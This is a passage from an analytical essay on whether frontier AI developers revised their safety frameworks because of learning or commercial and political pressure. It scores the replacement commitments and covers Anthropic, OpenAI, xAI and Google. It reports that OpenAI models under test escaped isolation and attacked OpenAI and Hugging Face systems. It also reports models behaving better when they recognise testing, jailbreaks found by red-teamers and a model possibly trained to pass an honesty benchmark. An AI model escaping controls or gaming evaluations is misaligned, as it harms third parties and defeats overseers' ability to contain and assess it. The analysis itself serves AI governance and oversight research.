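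Now suppose a company trying to please the government would have refused the government's main demand two days later only 10% of the time, while a company that wasn't would have refused 60% of the time. The company's refusal then counts 6 to 1 against the explanation that it was trying to please the government. Together, the two pieces of evidence make a link less likely than it seemed before we considered either. The figures are invented, but anyone defending the link would have to explain the refusal.

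The dispute could still have affected the release date. Mowshowitz's source said the board had approved the policy only very recently. Executives might have hurried it out while reporters were busy with the Pentagon, or had no time to reconsider a date they had already set. The public sequence of events can't settle this, but board minutes or the release schedule could.

Even if the denial is accurate and the Pentagon did not influence the policy, politics still could have. Anthropic had openly named the political climate as one of its reasons for the revision.

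### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, by contrast, began with an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

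On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. Eleven days later, it set out its new safeguards and said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the breach.

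OpenAI's account makes it possible to match several measures to one event or the other.

| Measure | Likely trigger |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The breach, since OpenAI did this immediately afterwards |
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the breach, which exposed a gap in monitoring |
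| Monitoring all other use of Astra with tools | Astra's test results, since OpenAI added this after its finding of 7 August |
| The strictest isolation for Astra and for models specialised in hacking | Both |

Separating the two events doesn't separate learning from pressure, however, because the breach taught OpenAI something new and put it under pressure at the same time. The new monitoring closes a gap that the breach exposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

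The breach also embarrassed OpenAI in front of lawmakers, rivals and future investors. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Lieu's website, says American lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Fortune points out that OpenAI's statement that it was "pacing" development echoed a public letter safety experts had signed after the breach.

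In this case, political and public pressure favoured stricter rules, while competition favoured getting back to work. OpenAI says the security changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It made them anyway, so something outweighed the commercial pressure, but that could have been new evidence, fear of regulation or fear of a second breach.

An earlier incident that stayed private would help to separate learning from pressure. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about this and tightened its controls only after the attack, public attention probably made the difference. If OpenAI had not noticed until the attack revealed the problem, learning is the better explanation. It would therefore be more useful to know when OpenAI's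 security staff first found out than to know anything in the August announcements.

The same article describes a lesson OpenAI drew for others. California's SB 53, a law OpenAI had once opposed, had not required disclosure of the breach. On 21 August the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training. The incident revealed a gap in the law, so this may be learning. But extending the law would also impose on rivals the burdens OpenAI had just accepted for itself, which made the lesson easy for the company to notice.

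Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times story that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as part of streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Neither the Financial Times nor OpenAI disputes that separate senior staff were responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A company that reorganises this work may have to rewrite parts of its framework anyway, so preparations for the share sale are another possible influence on the new text.

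### What OpenAI has published since August

OpenAI has since published a good deal about its practices, but apparently no new framework. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run. On 1 September it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under the existing framework and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, gives early guidelines for the safety documents that OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In mid-November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four outside organisations, and two days later *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards from training to release. None of these documents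 is a new Preparedness Framework, and neither is any of the nine items dated from 7 October to 9 November in OpenAI's *Safety* news listing.

OpenAI has therefore tightened its practice but has not yet shown which parts of its policy it will change, so outsiders can write down their predictions before the new text appears.

The breach exposed a weakness in the April 2025 version, which required safeguards against severe harm during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had not classified the models that attacked Hugging Face as Critical. If OpenAI is learning from the breach, it should extend the requirement to less capable models and turn its new monitoring and isolation into firm commitments.

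Pressure would be more likely to show in changes to OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. This promise did not constrain OpenAI until August 2026. Now that a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI knows more about whether the promise works and also has more reason to drop it. Anthropic was in the same position when it revised its policy. A new framework with stricter monitoring and a weaker promise to halt would suggest that both learning and pressure had shaped it.

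### When to answer "both" and when to leave the question open

Learning and pressure both explain a policy change if there is separate evidence for each, and if the company would probably have written something different if either had been absent. Anthropic's revision of its pause commitment comes close to meeting these conditions. If the company's tests had produced the strong evidence it hoped for, a pause might have persuaded others, and the case for keeping the commitment would have been much stronger. If rivals had been bound by equal rules, Anthropic could have paused without falling behind. The revision therefore seems to have depended on both the disappointing evidence and the competition.

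An explanation that cites both learning and pressure is more useful if it says which parts of the change each one explains. For version 3.0, experience explains much of the new structure, while competition helps explain why Anthropic removed the pause and why it wanted to act before a threshold forced it to.

When the available evidence would be about equally likely under each explanation, it is better to say that the cause can't be determined. For example, we can't tell why Anthropic stopped requiring itself to meet RAND's Security Level 4, because a company could have written the same policy whether it found the standard unachievable or too expensive. For the same reason, we can't tell whether Anthropic was so attentive to its rivals out of concern for safety or for sales.

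Even when the cause of a revision is undetermined, one explanation can be more likely than the other. Someone who already had good grounds to think pressure more likely than learning should still think so, but should stop citing the revision as further evidence.

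## Following up promised replacements

A developer that drops a rule usually promises something in its place, and outsiders can later check whether the developer delivered it. A developer that had found a better way to serve the rule's purpose should still want the substitute a year later, when reporters and critics have moved on, whereas one that made the promise mainly to soften criticism has little reason by then to spend money on it.

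In the earlier example, the evidence about Larkfield left odds of 3 to 16 for learning over pressure. Suppose Larkfield had also promised to have its new customer screening working within nine months. To use invented figures, a company that had learned from its mock attacks might deliver 80% of the time, and a company acting under pressure 40% of the time. Delivery would then double the odds to 6 to 16 and raise the probability of learning from 16% to 27%. Failure would be stronger evidence than delivery because it would be three times as likely under pressure (60% against 20%). It would cut the odds to 1 to 16 and the probability of learning to 6%.

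### A follow-through score

For each replacement, an outsider should record six things:

1. What the old commitment was for.
2. What the developer promised instead.
3. The deadline, if there was one.
4. Who verifies that the replacement arrived and works.
5. Whether it arrived, and in what form.
6. Whether it can stop a release, as the old rule could.

The answers can then be turned into points.

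| | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | On time and as promised | Late, altered or promised without a date | Not delivered |
| Verification | An outside party checks it and publishes freely | An outside party checks it under restrictions | The developer grades itself |
| Function | Does all of the old job | Does part of it | Does a different job |
| Stopping power | The developer must stop under stated conditions | Someone could use it to stop a release, but no rule requires it | None |

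The first two rows add up to a delivery score and the last two to a substitution score, each out of 4. The totals are best kept separate, because a company can deliver everything it promised even if it promised much less than it removed.

### What Anthropic promised in version 3.0

GovAI describes two new measures in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy as compensation for the pause commitment and other provisions that Anthropic dropped. One is a series of Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read each report and decide whether development and deployment plans can go ahead.

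The other is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic says these are public goals on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. Mowshowitz complains that the rest of the policy contains hardly any firm commitments about releases either.

Anthropic also promised external review of some Risk Reports. Review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions.

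Anthropic began work on risk reporting before it dropped the old rules. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from the company's models as practice for possible future obligations, and METR reviewed it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic published a similar report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The company had concluded that the model did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder.

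This early start is modest evidence of learning, because Anthropic was putting resources into the substitute before anyone had criticized version 3.0. It also means the Risk Reports were a smaller addition than they might have seemed in February.

### The Risk Reports arrived on schedule

Anthropic published the first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, just under six months later. The next is due by mid-February 2027.

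The second report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July and was published 30 days later, the longest gap the policy allows. Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

Some of the reports' contents were unflattering to Anthropic. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively worsened its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A company that published the reports only for publicity would have been tempted to omit the gap, but that would have been risky because Anthropic shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees.

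### What METR found when it checked

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times in 2026. Until November, Anthropic had not said that it had met the AI research threshold, so its policy did not yet require such reviews.

| Date of review | Subject | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak |
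| 8 May | Automated research, February Risk Report | Agreed that the risk was very low | The evidence did not establish this |
| 5 November | Automated research, August Risk Report | Agreed that the risk was low | Models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

In March, METR (2026) mainly doubted Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

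The May review was harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about what the model could do, and METR considered the results weak evidence, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, and would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

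METR recommended that Anthropic use more leading indicators of AI progress, and Anthropic cited leading indicators in August. The company may have been responding to METR's recommendation.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had calculated 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

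The public statement was defensible because it matched Anthropic's central estimate. But a factor of 2 was also the policy's threshold, and Anthropic left out its doubt about which side of that threshold it was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared 83 days after the report. Outsiders could hardly have found the problem sooner. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could argue that the underlying pace had not changed, but that the acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's internal models are included.

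### How independent the reviews were

The terms of the reviews varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of part of the August report, came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Still, a review that the company can veto is a weaker arrangement than the compulsory reviews described in the policy, in which reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like.

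METR had much better access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

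The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could accelerate other developers, which is a plausible safety reason and also a commercial one. METR was free to report that the redactions existed and to publish its main conclusions, one of which was awkward for Anthropic.

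### Which Roadmap goals Anthropic met

Anthropic logs each change to the Roadmap and keeps the original wording of old goals in an archive, *Previous goals*. The Roadmap had eight goals in spring 2026.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; Anthropic later postponed a follow-up deadline |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
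| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find more ways past safeguards than outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make many smaller security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added two areas |

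The goal of finding ways past safeguards had the clearest test. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared its results with those of outsiders paid to do the same. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of reaching this goal, so meeting it almost three months early suggests real effort. But Anthropic judged the result itself and has not yet published the fuller account it plans.

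Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, its description of how its models should behave, and to look for flaws in its own arguments that its models were safe. It ran the data check, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It admitted that it had not tested its safety arguments as extensively as it had intended.

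Dropping a check that finds nothing can reasonably count as learning. The shortfall in testing the safety arguments is harder to excuse, because Anthropic gave no reason for it. Anthropic retired the whole goal without setting a new one, so by 19 October the alignment part of the Roadmap had no dated goal. Three weeks later, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

The postponed security deadline is more informative. Anthropic had a project to work out what its systems would look like under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet. In May, it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the smaller security improvements instead. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated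 environments "in the near future".

This experience led Anthropic towards stricter security, as one would hope if the company is learning. The first phase was also supposed to produce a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Publishing those figures could help settle why Anthropic dropped its Security Level 4 requirement. The October update mentions work on measuring lost productivity but gives no numbers.

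### What versions 3.1 to 3.4 changed

A developer can also weaken a replacement by editing it after people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after version 3.0.

| Version | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Defined the doubling of AI progress, and stated that Anthropic may pause voluntarily | Settled an ambiguity in favour of a higher threshold |
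| 3.2 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | Excluded steady or slowing progress from the AI research threshold | Narrower |

Anthropic said that version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged that readers could have taken the old threshold to mean a doubling of either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. It chose a doubling of progress, which is much harder to reach.

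Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the difference. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms:

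required gain in researchers' productivity ≈ (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra thinks the true figure is now about ten, because each new improvement takes more work to find. Anthropic would therefore have crossed a threshold of doubled productivity much earlier. There is no evidence that Anthropic ever intended that reading, but the choice mattered more than a "clarification" usually does.

Version 3.3 raised the level of capability in the weapons threshold and lowered the level of damage. The Roadmap still has what appears to be the older wording, about models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In version 3.4, the model must be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

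Version 3.2 strengthened external review two months after the main announcement, when Anthropic had less to gain from publicity. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not used its new power to request a review by the time of the August report. He thought it should request one next time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes since February to the policy's rules on coverage dates and redactions.

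### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had crossed it. The outside scrutiny may have led Anthropic to say so sooner, but Anthropic had already warned that it was close.

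Anthropic lists five measures in version 3.4 that it plans to have in place at this threshold.

| Planned measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Experimental security projects | Broadly complete |
| "Eyes on everything" | Open in October; due 1 January 2027 |
| Systematic alignment assessments | In use, but Anthropic has retired the related goal |
| Attacking its own safeguards better than outsiders can | Complete |
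| Risk Reports with external review | Next report due by mid-February 2027 |

Anthropic had expected to reach the threshold as soon as early 2027 and to have finished most of its goals by then. It reached the threshold slightly early, with most of the work done. Monitoring may be the most serious gap. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's existing system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

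The external review condition may now apply to the next Risk Report, although Anthropic could argue that no single model has crossed the threshold. It has less reason to argue this because it has separately promised embedded outside evaluators deeper access.

Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. Amodei announced a voluntary pause on releases 20 days later, but none of the replacement measures required the pause.

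### What replaced OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and relied on other measures instead. Its investigations of misuse are the easiest of these to follow up, because it publishes reports on them.

OpenAI was already doing so before the revision. In May 2024, it described five covert influence campaigns that had used its models, from Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel. It rated none of them above 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 for how far a campaign spreads. OpenAI published further reports in June and October 2025. By the October report, it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some engaged in scams and hacking.

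OpenAI therefore continued the investigations after most people had stopped discussing the removed category. Well before the revision, the 2024 findings had also given it some reason to believe that real campaigns were less effective than people had feared. Both facts slightly favour the explanation that OpenAI revised its policy because of what it had learned.

But the investigations hardly replace the rule against releasing models that were too persuasive, because OpenAI was already doing them before it dropped the rule. They also address a narrower danger. OpenAI can ban a network that posts propaganda, but there is no network to ban if a chatbot changes its users' minds. OpenAI also can't tell from a report on past campaigns how persuasive its next model will be.

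OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and sets no deadline for the reports. Outsiders can sometimes find the posts OpenAI describes, but they can't tell how many campaigns it missed.

### Scores for the four replacements

| Replacement | Arrival | Verification | Delivery score | Function | Stopping power | Substitution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | 2 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
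| Anthropic's Roadmap | 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| External review of Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| OpenAI's misuse investigations | 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 |

Several of these points are debatable. The Roadmap scores low on delivery because one goal was retired and there was no outside grading, which is harsh given that Anthropic met four goals and kept a public record of the rest. External review gets full marks for function because METR has published detailed criticism, whereas Anthropic's earlier policy asked outside experts for comments.

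Whether the replacements can stop a developer is less debatable, because none of the four requires it to hold back a model. For Anthropic, this is only weak evidence of commercial pressure, because a company that sincerely believed pausing was futile while others continued would also not have replaced its pause commitment with another binding rule to stop. The evidence is somewhat stronger for OpenAI, because it kept such rules for other dangers.

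### When delivery says little about motive

So far, Anthropic has had to keep its promises under public scrutiny. Through the spring and summer it faced critics of version 3.0, and by October it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Missing a deadline for a Risk Report would have embarrassed it in front of investors as well as safety researchers. Such pressure can lead a company to publish on time, so Anthropic's record doesn't fully show whether it values the reports or its reputation for publishing them.

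Some promises are also too easy to be informative. Anthropic said it was "highly confident" of meeting both of its goals for April, starting some projects and finishing an internal report. Almost any company would have met them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The two goals it was only moderately confident of meeting are a better test. It met one early and fell short on part of the other.

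Lateness is ambiguous too, because research projects overrun when they are hard, and a developer that never misses a goal may be setting easy ones. It helps to find out where the staff and money went instead. When Anthropic postponed its security project in May, it moved people to other security work, which fits a change of priorities within safety. If it misses its monitoring deadline on 1 January 2027 because the engineers were needed for a product launch, pressure would be the better explanation.

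## Telling symbolic from substantive policies

Comparing a new rule with the one it replaced assumes that the old rule affected the company's behaviour, but some rules have very little effect. A company may publish a promise because investors, officials and other companies expect one, and then carry on as before. If it later deletes the promise, critics will report that it has weakened its safety policy, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

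### Why organisations keep rules they don't follow

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in their classic paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their departments, plans and written procedures because other people see these as marks of a well-run organisation. A school or hospital that has them finds it easier to get money and public trust, whether or not they help with the work. If a rule gets in the way of the work, the organisation can officially keep the rule while staff do something else, a practice called decoupling. This works only if nobody looks closely, so such organisations tend to avoid inspecting themselves.

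James Westphal and Edward Zajac looked for decoupling in promises that outsiders can check. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), they compared the pay plans that several hundred of the largest American companies adopted with the awards those companies later made. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), they compared the share buybacks that companies announced with the shares they then bought. Many companies adopted a pay plan and barely used it, or announced a buyback and bought few shares or none. Both were more common at companies whose chief executives had more power over their boards. Companies were also more likely not to follow through on a buyback if they had failed to do so before, or if they shared directors with other companies that had.

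Announcing a safety framework is like announcing a share buyback, in that the company gets approval at once and bears most of the burden later. But a company's accounts show how many shares it bought, and there is no comparable record of safety work. Even when the accounts show that a company stopped buying shares, it may have had a good reason, such as a rise in the share price.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't do what its policy promises. This would be the case if Larkfield promised to screen its customers and never did. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation does what it promised, but this contributes little to the policy's purpose. An example would be Larkfield screening every customer with a form that any attacker could fill in falsely.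 Bromley and Powell argued that means-ends decoupling becomes more common as outsiders demand more proof of compliance, because organisations then have to carry out their policies whether or not the policies work.

### How this affects the question of motive

Suppose Larkfield promised to hire outside auditors every year, never hired any, and then deleted the promise. It can't have deleted the promise to save money, because it wasn't paying for any audits. By deleting it, Larkfield avoids embarrassment and, where the law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, a possible fine. The deletion also makes its policy more accurate. AI Lab Watch made this point about the audits OpenAI had promised in its first framework.

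A rule that has never applied is different from a rule that a company ignored. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before any model had triggered it, so nobody can know whether the company would have paused. The commitment still affected behaviour, as Karnofsky describes the pressure it put on staff to find that models were below the thresholds.

| The old rule | What the company saves by weakening it | What the public loses |
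|---|---|---|
| Applied, but the company ignored it | Embarrassment and legal risk | A standard for criticising the company |
| Had not yet applied | A possible future cost | Future protection, if the company would have complied |
| The company followed it, with little benefit to safety | Wasted effort | Very little |
| The company followed it, and it made models safer | A real cost | Real protection |

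If following a rule has burdened a company, the company has more reason to give in to pressure to change it, but also more experience to learn from. Evidence that the rule constrained the company therefore doesn't by itself favour either pressure or learning as the explanation for a change. It does undermine the defence that the company only tidied up the rule's wording.

### Signs that a rule had force

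A rule had force if it made the company do something it would otherwise not have done. The best signs are sacrifices, such as money spent, staff moved from other work, or a launch delayed until the safeguards were ready. If Meyer and Rowan are right that organizations avoid inspecting what they keep for display, a company that searches for its own failures is also less likely to be keeping a rule for that purpose.

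The safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 are a good test because the company's policy required them at a particular threshold.

| Sign | What is known about the ASL-3 safeguards |
|---|---|
| Work done because of the rule | Anthropic says it developed better classifiers in order to comply |
| Money | "Reasonable costs", with no figure |
| Staff | No figure |
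| Delayed launch | Anthropic mentions none |
| Applied in doubtful cases | Yes, before Anthropic was sure that a model had crossed the threshold |
| Search for failures | Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the safeguards, and later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers |
| Survived revision | Mostly; Anthropic narrowed the security requirement that same month but kept the safeguards in version 3.0 |

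When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it called the old policy a successful "forcing function" that led teams to treat safeguards as launch requirements. This is the company's own flattering account, but it was awkward to give in an announcement that loosened the policy, because the old rules' success makes it harder to justify dropping any of them.

Anthropic might have built classifiers even without the rule. It notes that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers, which could mean that any careful developer would have done so at that point. OpenAI's example doesn't show whether a developer would do so without a rule, because OpenAI also had a framework that required safeguards for models with High biological capability.

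The rule about weapons probably constrained Anthropic, at least for the classifiers. The security half is more doubtful, because Anthropic exempted itself from having to stop some insiders just as the requirement took effect. This history makes it more likely that Anthropic would also have tried to keep its promises about more dangerous models, but it had left most of the safeguards for those models undefined. Dropping the pause commitment therefore removed a real constraint, but it is hard to say how large a one, because Anthropic had not decided what would end a pause.

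OpenAI made more visible sacrifices after the Hugging Face breach, when it paused training and devoted computing power to monitoring. But the breach would probably have forced OpenAI to act even without a framework, so these measures are weaker evidence that the framework itself influenced its decisions.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025, xAI published a framework that required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK before release (xAI, 2025). MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

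Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the company's new coding model. It did not mention the limit. xAI argued that the result was not worrying because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant, and because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, an earlier model. But xAI also acknowledged that people could use it for general chat, which was why it had run the test.

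AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit made no exception for a model's purpose or capabilities. Elsewhere in the framework, xAI left room for a possible exception by writing that the benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. xAI could have argued in the model card that a coding model qualified, but it did not. Of the four cases discussed here, this is the clearest example of policy-practice decoupling.

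The limit would have done little for safety even if xAI had kept it. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when asked to support a conclusion, which has almost nothing to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals. A model can also pass without being honest very often, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied 63% of the time but was honest only 14%. The rule was therefore also a case of means-ends decoupling.

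xAI (2025) repeated the limit word for word in its December version, just before California's law exposed companies to penalties for breaking their own frameworks. A company worried mainly about legal risk would probably have removed the number then. In June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped both MASK and the limit, and now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks "acceptable".

The old limit had made no difference for Grok Code Fast 1, so removing it looks partly like a correction. But it may have affected a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports scored 49%, just under the limit. The score might be a coincidence, or xAI might have trained the model to pass. If it did, the limit had started to affect training before xAI deleted it, though a model trained to pass a test isn't necessarily more honest elsewhere.

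### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The group argued that the release also broke California's law.

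OpenAI had anticipated the objection in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. In Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), a spokesperson said that indirect tests and the company's Safety Advisory Group supported this conclusion, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

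Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, according to Gallagher. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The condition OpenAI described was hard for anyone to check, because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy, which its framework lists only as a subject for research. The system card also contains some contrary evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That may fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but without a threshold outsiders can't tell.

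OpenAI could honestly have discovered a drafting error, because companies often find out what their rules mean only when they have to apply them. But it announced its narrower reading when the rule would first have required something of it, and conceded that its existing monitoring would not have met the standard. One would also expect this if the rule had become a burden. Because OpenAI changed its interpretation but not the framework's text, comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the change.

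OpenAI took its other duties for the same model more seriously. It treated the model as High without being certain that the model met the threshold, and it monitored conversations for misuse. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking part of the system and found six universal jailbreaks, methods that got past the safeguards on every test question. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the six should not delay the launch because it had other defences, including the ability to ban accounts. OpenAI therefore had to do a good deal of work under the rule on misuse but apparently nothing new under the rule on misalignment, a difference an outsider would miss by asking only whether the whole framework was symbolic.

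The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who said that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about its thresholds but promised a technical report. The breach suggests that the missing safeguards were worth having, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the models involved were newer. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and use of its models with tools.

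OpenAI has promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework. If it adds the autonomy condition, a coder using Zhu's method would record a weakened commitment, even though OpenAI has been following the narrower rule since at least February.

### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

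The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the updated Deep Think. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had also run further safety evaluations, which had shown that it could launch the model safely. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

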